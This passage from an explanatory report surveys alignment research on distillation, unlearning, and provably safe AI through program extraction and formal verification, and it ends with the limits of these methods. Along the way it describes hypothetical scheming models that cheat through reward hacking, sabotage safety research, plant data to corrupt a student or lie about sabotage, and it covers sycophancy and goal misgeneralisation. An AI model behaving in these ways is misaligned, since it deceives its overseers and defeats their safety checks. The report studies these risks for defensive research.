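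$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top$$

records how much the changes vary in each direction. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

Suppose the average change is 1 along the trait and 5 along some skill, with variances of 0.01 and 5. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each part by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate stays close to the trait direction if the trait varies much less than any skill, relative to its average, and the tasks don't require it.

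They tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, using nine tasks to estimate the direction and a tenth to check it. Subtracting the student's change along that direction removed the preference and barely affected performance on the task. When they subtracted several times that amount, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let someone identify a trait they hadn't suspected.

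The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues recommend it as a screening tool and leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to later work. A concealed objective would probably be conditional in this way. It might also help the model do its tasks, which would violate the assumption that the trait is incidental.

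### Abilities that a fresh student leaves behind

Unlearning aims to remove an ability from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The usual methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, investigated whether the ability returns because current methods only imperfectly reproduce the behavior of a model that never learned it.

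The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an "oracle" model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They trained a student with random starting weights in the same way. They then attacked all three models by fine-tuning them on Korean at ten learning rates, and recorded the attacker's best result across those rates at each step count.

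The bilingual model retained some knowledge of Korean even though its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly. It relearned Korean quickly, while the random student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. Arithmetic models showed the same pattern when the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

A developer with an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that still had the ability but had been trained to suppress it, using three standard methods. One of them, MaxEnt, pushes a model towards giving every token equal probability on unwanted text. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, close to uniform guessing, and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The suppressed model could quickly relearn Korean, but a randomly initialized student trained to copy its outputs learned it far more slowly.

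The student's resistance depended on how well the unlearning method suppressed the ability in the teacher. RMU left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with about 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. Distilling from the RMU teacher improved resistance less than distilling from the MaxEnt teacher.

### Trading robustness against compute

Training a new student from random weights costs about as much as the original training. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called UNDO, which stands for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They suppress the ability, damage the suppressed model's weights, and then repair the damaged model by training it to match the suppressed model's outputs. The damage follows

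$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. At these settings the formula mostly shrinks the weights, and shrinking them without any noise also works.

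They measure robustness as

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where each $P$ is a model's performance on the unwanted task after an attack, and the filtered model never saw that task in training. If the attack restored accuracy to 80% in the unlearned model, 20% in the filtered one and 35% in the UNDO model, robustness would be 45/60 = 0.75.

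Heavier damage made the model more robust but took more training to repair. In the language experiment, robustness and repair training both rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it.

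The results are weaker for a more realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose questions test hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn in both subjects under several kinds of attack. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability.

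Lee and colleagues could use only mild damage here, with $\alpha = 0.25$. At 0.6, the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. The repair used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number in Gemma's original training. They expect companies with more compute and the original data to do better, which is plausible but untested.

### Why the results differ

The student's starting weights explain much of the apparent conflict.

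| Experiment | Student's starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from an owl-loving teacher | Same as the teacher's | Preference passes |
| Three meaningless outputs on noise | Same as the teacher's | Digit recognition passes |
| Scores from a judge with a trait | From a different model than the judge's | No transfer detected |
| Outputs of a model that never knew Korean | From a bilingual model | Korean stays, hidden |
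| Outputs of a model with suppressed Korean | Random | Korean mostly left behind |

In the subliminal experiments, a student that shared its teacher's starting weights could learn from faint traces in the data that a different model could not use. In the unlearning experiments, training on outputs only suppressed an ability, which remained in the old weights. UNDO varies how much of the old weights the student starts with, and its unlearning is more robust when less of them remains. A developer who wants distillation to leave something behind therefore has good reason to start the student from unrelated weights.

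Starting from fresh weights is not sufficient, though, because the training data may teach any student the unwanted behaviour or ability. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised most 3s without training on one, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits showed how they resembled a 3. Lee and colleagues' teachers had learned to give uninformative predictions on Korean text, so their outputs contained little such information. If a teacher used its Korean while answering questions in English, some of that ability might pass to the student.

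Dispositions are also generally easier to pass on than abilities. A new ability usually takes a lot of information to specify, while a disposition may only select among things a model can already do. Choosing a favourite among 16 animals, for instance, takes four bits, and ten thousand lines of numbers can easily carry that much. Abilities can still be passed on, as *Beyond Owls* and the digit network show.

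Lee and colleagues removed abilities and tested how quickly they returned. They did not test whether a fresh student would avoid inheriting a disposition such as deceptiveness, which is an important gap for alignment. A student trained on broad text will learn to represent villains and liars anyway, and even weak traces of the disposition in the teacher's answers might then be enough to make it adopt one of those characters.

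The proposal's methods differ in how easily they can pass on the teacher's hidden traits. Extraction keeps the teacher's weights, so any abilities or dispositions hidden in them remain available. The Minitron student began with half of its teacher's layers, so it shares many starting weights with the teacher, and subliminal learning might work on it. Circuit distillation can use a student with unrelated weights, but that student has its own hidden abilities and dispositions.

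### Distilling on selected trajectories

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests using ordinary output distillation to remove misalignment from a powerful model. Developers would take a weaker model they trust and train it on records of the powerful model's work on many tasks. The weaker model would have about as many parameters as the powerful one and should end up about as capable.

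The hope is that developers can choose these trajectories much more carefully than the data that first made the powerful model capable. For example, that model may have been trained by reinforcement learning in settings where it often cheated by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking). This could have made it a schemer, a model that pursues its own aims while pretending to cooperate. Developers could not just discard the attempts where it cheated, because the model was also learning useful skills from them and would have learned to evade an imperfect filter. Once the model is capable, developers can train it not to cheat on some set of tasks, have it complete those tasks, filter out any remaining cheating, and use the results to train a model that has never learned to scheme.

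Redwood Research also has a more speculative hope that the student might predict what a range of possible schemers would do without becoming a single consistent schemer itself. Some of those schemers would have poor strategies that developers could detect. Further training on the work of people or trustworthy weaker models might then stop the student from imitating schemers altogether.

The post describes several ways in which this could fail:

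- Some harmful trajectories may be too subtle to filter out. A scheming teacher could sabotage safety research in ways that reviewers miss, or deliberately plant data that corrupt the student.
- Harmless trajectories may still reveal so much about the teacher that the student develops a similar internal structure, with similar safety problems.
- Whatever made the teacher misaligned may also act on the student. If training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, choosing better data will not help, and the post calls this case close to hopeless.

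For subtly harmful data, Redwood Research suggests questioning the student during training, because at some point it might understand a piece of sabotage well enough to report it but not yet be misaligned enough to lie about it.

Subliminal learning makes the risk of a similar internal structure more serious, especially for the version of the plan that needs the least compute. Redwood Research's central example distils skills learned through reinforcement learning back into the base model that the training started from. The teacher and student then share starting weights, which is when traits pass most easily, and Askin and colleagues found that filtering did not stop the transfer. A student with random starting weights would avoid this but need much more compute. Partially damaging the student's weights, as UNDO does, might be a reasonable compromise, although Lee and colleagues tested it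 only on abilities.

Redwood Research considers these techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and says it is hard to predict how well they would work. Given the results on shared weights, that rating seems fair for a student initialized independently of the teacher, but somewhat optimistic for one that starts from the teacher's base model.

### Whether to copy internals

In a footnote, Redwood Research excludes any distillation that uses a model's internals. This includes training one model's activations to imitate another's, as circuit distillation does, and starting a student from pruned parts of the teacher, as extraction does. Redwood says these methods would lose many of the properties that make distillation desirable for safety.

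The post does not list those properties, but its argument suggests what they are. People can read a trajectory and reject it, but a list of activations is much harder to judge. Copying internals also deliberately makes the student similar to the teacher, and that similarity could carry over misalignment. If a scheming teacher has some control over its activations, it could use them to influence the student.

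The strength of this objection depends on what a method copies. It is strongest against methods that match whole layers, such as interchange training and OPMD, because nobody has checked what else those layers represent. It also applies to extraction, since superposition leaves fragments of other computations in the remaining weights. It is weaker against Wadhwa and colleagues' circuit distillation, which matches only a few chosen heads. But their loss compares each head's whole activation, and a head that tracks objects might also carry information about the teacher's persona. Lee and colleagues explored distillation on activations as well as outputs, but they report no results showing whether this preserves the robustness.

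Copying outputs is not safe either, and may pass on more than copying a narrow internal target would. A student that matches the teacher's full distribution receives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, and Askin and colleagues found that this passed on more misalignment than text alone. The quote-closing circuit represents the type of quotation mark with one number, so a student that had to match only that number would get very little information about anything else in the teacher. The risk depends on how much the target reveals about unwanted parts of the teacher, whether the target comes from outputs or internals.

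Internals can also distinguish between models that produce the same trajectories. A schemer and an honest model could produce identical work on every selected task, so a student would receive the same data from either. Drori's pruned circuits had the same problem on a small scale, since two different rules fitted all the sentences used to find the circuits. If researchers knew which mechanism made a model honest, requiring the student to use it could rule out students that behave well on the selected tasks without being honest.

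This reply works only if researchers understand the circuit well enough to copy it without copying its surroundings. They understand circuits for quotation marks that well, but not circuits for honesty. Current circuit distillation also trains on the teacher's answers, so it keeps the risks of output distillation and adds its own. Redwood Research's caution about teachers that might be scheming is justified for now. It would be safer to train a student with unrelated starting weights on selected trajectories and have it match a few well-understood values inside the teacher.

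## Turning a learned mechanism into code or a proof

A student network can inherit hidden traits from its teacher because nobody can read all of its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose avoiding this problem by deploying an ordinary program instead of a network. A network would first learn the task, and a person or, more likely, another AI system would rewrite what it learned as the program. A proof would then show that the program meets a specification that people control. The program would be "aligned by construction" in the strong sense for whatever the specification covers.

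### Learning with a network and running a program

Networks learn well because their outputs change smoothly with their weights, so training can follow a gradient towards better weights, whereas a search through possible programs has no gradient. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that this advantage matters only during training. After that, a network is just one way to organise a large parallel computation, and they expect conventional software running the same algorithm to perform as well.

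They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and AI systems could do the rest. Those systems would not have to be trustworthy, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a program of about 300 lines can check any given proof. A scheming AI with no control over the checker could safely write the code and the proof, except that it could hide harmful behaviour in anything the specification doesn't cover.

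This approach also removes two of the six conditions for alignment by construction: that the extracted circuit is complete, and that the student runs the same computation as the circuit. Researchers don't need to know whether the program matches the network, because if they extract it incorrectly, either the proof fails or the program meets the specification anyway.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can make very powerful AI safe. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of a theory. They infer that if there is no proof that a system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the proof is. For some systems, the shortest proof might amount to trying every input, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts from a vocabulary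 of 50,000 tokens. A system could therefore be safe without anyone being able to find a proof short enough to check.

### How MIPS extracts a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction step for small networks. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory called the hidden state. At step $i$ the network reads $x_i$, updates its hidden state $h_i$ and produces an output $y_i$:

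$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

MIPS first trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest one that does the task perfectly on a test batch. The weights of this network usually look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. Suppose the update is linear, $h_i = Wh_{i-1} + Vx_i + b$, and the output depends on $Uh_i$. Any invertible matrix $A$ then gives an equivalent network with

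$$W' = AWA^{-1}, \quad V' = AV, \quad b' = Ab, \quad U' = UA^{-1}$$

MIPS chooses $A$ to make the weights as simple as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For example, for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this simplification had five complicated update rules with constants such as 190 and 480. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

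MIPS next turns the hidden states into bits or integers. On some tasks they fall into a few tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for the four values of a pair of bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. On other tasks the hidden states lie on a regular grid. For example, if a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, these equal $1.5k + 0.2$ for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the program only needs to store the integer $k$.

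The functions $f$ and $g$ are now tables of bits or integers, and MIPS searches for simple formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it compares several correct logical formulas and keeps the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and then searches by brute force through formulas of up to six symbols.

One of the extracted programs adds two binary numbers, starting from the last digit. Its hidden state has four clusters, which encode the output digit and a carry digit $c$. If the current digits of the two numbers are $x$ and $y$, the program computes

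$$\text{output} = c \oplus x \oplus y, \qquad c_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c + x + y > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 (binary 011) and 1 (binary 001), the program starts with two 1s, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then has a carry, a 1 and a 0, so it again outputs 0 and carries 1. Finally, it has only the carry, so it outputs 1. Read in the usual order, the result is 100, which is 4. This is the ordinary method of column addition, which the network had learned from examples alone.

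The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), includes a formal proof that this program is correct for all pairs of 10-digit binary numbers. For the proof, the researchers translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with automated proof tools. A computer could also have tested every pair, since there are only about a million. Such a proof becomes valuable for longer numbers, where exhaustive testing is impossible.

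MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 Turbo had to infer each rule from lists of ten items, with three attempts, while MIPS started from a network that had already learned the task from a large amount of data. Michaud and colleagues also left out tasks that their networks could not learn. They claim only that the two methods complement each other and that fully automatic extraction is possible.

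MIPS is fragile. It extracted addition in base 2 but failed in every base from 3 to 7. It also failed to extract programs that find the most common number in a list, because the networks stored a continuous quantity that did not fall into clusters. The 32 networks it succeeded on each had a hidden state of seven numbers or fewer. Michaud and colleagues left transformers and much larger networks to future work.

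### What the 96% figure measures

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark makes the same proposal with newer evidence. He uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI system write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. He says that success at the easier task of verifying existing code rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models 782 existing Dafny programs with specifications and had them supply what Dafny needed to complete the proofs. The 96% is the share of programs that at least one of several models could verify, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, verified 89%. The earlier 68% was also for a single model, Claude 3 Opus, so the fair comparison is with the 89%, and that increase is still rapid progress.

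The models did worse when they also had to write the code. The table shows results for three languages, with up to five attempts on most tasks.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

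A proof can be valid even when the specification it proves doesn't capture what was intended. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

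In these experiments, language models wrote programs and proofs from specifications, and nobody extracted an algorithm from a trained network. The results are therefore good evidence that the proof step is becoming easier, but not evidence about extraction. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that it can export as code will grow with its intelligence. He compares cats, which cannot code at all, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know. But people recognise faces easily and cannot write down how, so intelligence may not be enough to make every skill exportable.

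### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers may be able to prove something about a network even if nobody can rewrite it as a program. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different starting points, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92% over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

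The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers differ by one, the larger gets about 77% of the attention and the other gets most of the rest.

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a program $C$ that computes a number from the weights of a network $M$. The second is a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the true accuracy:

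$$C(M) \le \Pr_t\big[M(t) = \max(t)\big]$$

where $t$ is a random input of four numbers. The argument is short, so the length of the proof depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations $C$ performs. The table compares four of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
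| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check only pairs, with an averaging trick | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Check only pairs, without the trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The first strategy requires no understanding of the network. The second uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't distort the output more than the worst single wrong number could. It therefore checks only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives about 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴ inputs. It also ignores the order of the numbers as far as possible by assuming the worst order, which is one reason its guarantee is weaker.

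Checking only pairs is cheaper still, but it loses track of how the parts of the computation are related. Suppose a margin is the sum of $f(x,y)$ and $g(y,z)$. The simplest bound takes the minimum of each part separately:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,\big[f(x,y) + g(y,z)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z)$$

This is valid but gives a weaker bound than necessary, because the two minimums may occur at different values of $y$. For example, let $f$ be 0 when $y = 0$ and 10 when $y = 1$. Let $g$ average 10 when $y = 0$ and 0 when $y = 1$, and stay within 1 of that average as $z$ varies. The sum is always at least 9, but the simple bound can be as low as 0 − 1 = −1. The averaging trick moves the average of $g$ for each $y$ into the first part, which is then always 10. The remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 9. The trick works only because $g$ depends mostly on $y$, which the researchers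 knew from studying the network. In the table, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

When someone leaves structure out of a proof, they must either check every case, which lengthens the proof, or assume the worst about the part they don't understand, which weakens the bound. Gross and colleagues also found that, even among equally long proofs, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted their simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a general method for scoring mechanistic explanations. This is a stricter test than faithfulness under ablation, because the proof assumes that the parts an explanation leaves out take the most harmful values.

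The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. One hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically sum to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors in a network don't compound. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but this would lose the certainty that is part of a proof's appeal.

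These proofs also guarantee only average accuracy. With a bound of 95.3%, the model could still get nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, and an adversary could choose one of them. Gross and colleagues' method could in principle bound other performance measures, including safety measures, but only formally defined ones.

### Verifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of statement, which holds for every input in a region. They start from a set of images $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and consider all images within a small distance $\epsilon$ of any of them. A circuit $C$ is "input-robust" if its outputs stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's outputs throughout that region:

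$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_M(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } \lVert z - x_j\rVert \le \epsilon \text{ for some } j$$

This resembles what the proposal's completeness condition requires, but only for a small part of the possible inputs. *Certified Circuits* guarantees only which components belong to a circuit.

To prove the statement, Hadad and colleagues use a neural-network verifier, software that calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. They join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input, so the verifier can bound the difference between their outputs. Sharing the input matters for the same reason as the averaging trick. Suppose the model computes $2z$, the circuit computes $1.9z$, and $z$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference is $0.1z$, which is at most 0.06. If the verifier bounded the two outputs separately, it would calculate a range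 of 0.8 to 1.2 for the model and 0.76 to 1.14 for the circuit, and the bound on their difference would be 0.44.

Much like ACDC, the search removes components one at a time, but it makes a removal permanent only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit is still input-robust. The table compares this with a search that checks only sampled inputs. "Robust" is the percentage of circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. Size is the number of neurons for handwritten digits and the number of convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other tasks.

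| Task | Robust, sampled search | Robust, verified search | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

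The sampled search averaged less than a second on every task, but its circuits often failed on inputs close to the images used to find them. The verified circuits avoided these failures with about 0.7 to 3.3 more components on average, depending on the task. Ordinary faithfulness tests can evidently miss failures that a few more components would fix.

Hadad and colleagues also address the choice of ablation. They can require a circuit to stay close to the model for any signals the removed components could send on inputs in the region. Depending on the task, 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement.

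A third result concerns unnecessary components that a search can miss when it removes one part at a time. For example, a circuit might have one part that gives the right answer and two that each flip it. Removing either flipping part breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working, so the search would keep all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to pass both of their robustness tests and certain conditions on the regions hold. This would help anyone who wants an extracted model with no unnecessary parts.

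The networks are small image classifiers, mostly from the benchmarks of the annual competition for verifiers, and the regions' $\epsilon$ values come from the same competition. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Language poses an additional problem. A small change to an image usually leaves its meaning intact, so it makes sense to check the region around the image. But a harmful request and a polite paraphrase of it may have very different activations, so a region around one would probably not include the other.

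The proofs also compare the circuit only with the model. If the model misclassifies a road sign, an input-robust circuit will generally misclassify it too. Nobody has a formal definition of what a road sign looks like, so nobody can prove that the model classifies signs correctly.

### Tasks with no short program or specification

The main objection to this approach is that open-ended tasks may have neither a formal statement of what people want nor a short program that does it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes several sceptics, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI system would keep to a goal such as treating people safely. He thought such a proof might be possible only for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computation.

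Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that software can replace a trained network without losing performance is also less convincing for open-ended tasks. Some program always exists, since a table listing the right output for every input is a program, but a table for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows. MIPS succeeded because its tasks followed short rules. Much of what a language model learns may be facts and loose regularities that no short rule captures. In that case, a faithful program would be about as long as the network and no easier to verify.

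Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people can do plenty of valuable work before anyone tries to specify human values. Many useful tools have requirements that people can state exactly, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Tegmark says that his group and its collaborators are verifying the messaging app Signal. Tools like these can have both a short program and a formal specification, and a proof would protect them from attackers of any intelligence, as long as the specification and its assumptions about the hardware are right.

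For many narrow tools, programmers already know a suitable algorithm, so there is no need to train a network. Extracting a program from a trained network is most useful for problems whose solutions are easy to specify but hard to find. For example, anyone can check that a school timetable never gives a teacher two classes at once, but finding a good timetable quickly is difficult. If a network learned a better method, a program extracted from it could be both new and provably correct. Language models can also write such programs directly, so extraction is worthwhile mainly when a network can do something that no AI system can yet write a program for.

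People can also use a small verified program to restrict what a network can do, even if nobody understands the network. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before allowing it. The pharmacy's model could recommend doses while a verified program blocked any dose above the legal maximum, however the model arrived at it. This requires a formal rule and control over every route by which the model can act, but not an identified circuit. The program would stop an overdose but not plausible, harmful advice, because no one has a formal rule for recognising bad advice.

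## Alignment problems that this method does not reach

Suppose researchers find a complete circuit and build a small model that runs only that computation. The small model then does what one part of the large model did. Whether that is good depends on what that part was doing, which new situations the small model encounters, what people connect it to, and who uses it.

### Deciding what to copy

A faithful copy keeps the circuit's faults. Naseem cites work that identified circuits for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. If the circuit for "helpful answers" includes that tendency, an exact copy will have it too. Tests of faithfulness can't detect this, because they compare the circuit with the teacher and not with what people wanted. In the standard engineering terms that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses, accurate copying helps with verification (checking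 that the system was built correctly) but not with validation (checking that it was the right system to build).

Someone also has to choose which circuits to distil. Naseem describes research that found separate features for duty-based, consequence-based and virtue-based moral reasoning, which are active in different contexts. Models trained mostly on English text represent individualist ethics more strongly than communitarian ethics, and multilingual models may judge the same case differently in different languages. A team that used English prompts to find a circuit for moral judgement would be choosing between these outlooks, perhaps without noticing.

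Developers usually optimise a measurable proxy for what they value instead of writing out what they value. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Skalse and colleagues showing that this is rarely safe. A proxy is hackable if some change in how a model chooses actions (its policy) raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If policies may choose actions at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant.

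Suppose three actions are truly worth 10, 4 and 0, and a proxy scores them 10, 6 and 0. The proxy ranks the actions correctly, but it can still misrank policies. A policy that picks the first or third action with equal probability is worth 5 and scores 5, while a policy that always picks the second is worth 4 and scores 6, so anyone comparing the two by the proxy would choose the worse one. The problem disappears here if policies can't choose at random, and Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist for some restricted sets of policies. A circuit's score on a set of honesty prompts is also a proxy, so researchers who keep whichever circuit scores highest run the same risk.

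Defenders can reply that every alignment method involves a choice of values, and that this one makes the choice visible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback merges the raters' preferences into a single reward, which according to Naseem often reflects the majority's preferences and leaves out everyone else's. A team that assembled a model from labelled circuits would have a list of the circuits it used, and other people could object to that list. This is an advantage if the labels are accurate, but people would still have to agree on a better list.

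### Right in training and wrong elsewhere

A mechanism can produce the right behaviour on every input that researchers study and still direct the model toward a different goal on new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

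Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they define it by two conditions. The agent gets a low reward in the new environment, and its path $\tau$ satisfies, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path for an agent that pursues some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability of the same path under policies that were not optimised for anything. An agent that kept bumping into walls would get a low reward but fail the second condition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. The CoinRun agent meets this condition too, since it could have reached many of the coins it ran past.

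If researchers extracted this agent's circuit using the training levels, the copy would collect every coin in those levels and ignore a coin anywhere else. Drori's pruned circuits failed because they departed from the original model's rule, but here the original rule is the problem, so more accurate copying doesn't help. Greater ability may even make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings and a biased estimate of reward. Improving its model of the surroundings makes it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

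More varied training is the obvious remedy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But the researchers knew that they needed to vary the coin's position. Even after they had seen the agent ignore the coin, they needed further experiments to establish that it was moving right and not heading for the wall at the end of the level.

Reading the circuit could help with this. If nothing in the agent's circuit responded to coins, researchers would have reason to suspect that the agent had learned the wrong goal before they saw it fail, much as Gao and colleagues predicted their bracket counter's errors.

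The training history may also help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then gave them pairs of objects that they had never had to choose between. They modelled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as

$$\sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

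where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are fixed scores for that agent. With scores of 1 and 0, for instance, the agent would choose $A$ about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest, although nothing in the training required consistent preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second. Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history, using a model with only a few variables. These are deliberately simple mazes, but the results suggest that misgeneralisation has a structure that people could learn to anticipate.

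### Harmless parts that do harm together

A useful assistant would need many circuits. If each of 20 modules behaves as intended on 97% of inputs, independently of the others, all 20 do so on only

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

or 54% of inputs. To get back to 97% for the whole system, each module would have to behave as intended on about 99.85% of inputs. The independence assumption matters a great deal. If the modules all fail on the same inputs, the system still works on 97% of them, and if no two ever fail together, it works on only 40%.

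This calculation assumes that harm starts with a faulty module, but modules can also do harm together when each works as intended. For example, one module might draft several versions of a report, another might predict how much a manager will like each version, and a third might send the version with the highest prediction. No module plans anything, but together they select the draft predicted to please the manager most, even if it is misleading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises an argument by Nate Soares that deception can arise in this way without anyone designing a deceptive part, so someone inspecting the system might find only benign goals and reasoning. The argument is theoretical, but it applies directly to a method that approves circuits one at a time.

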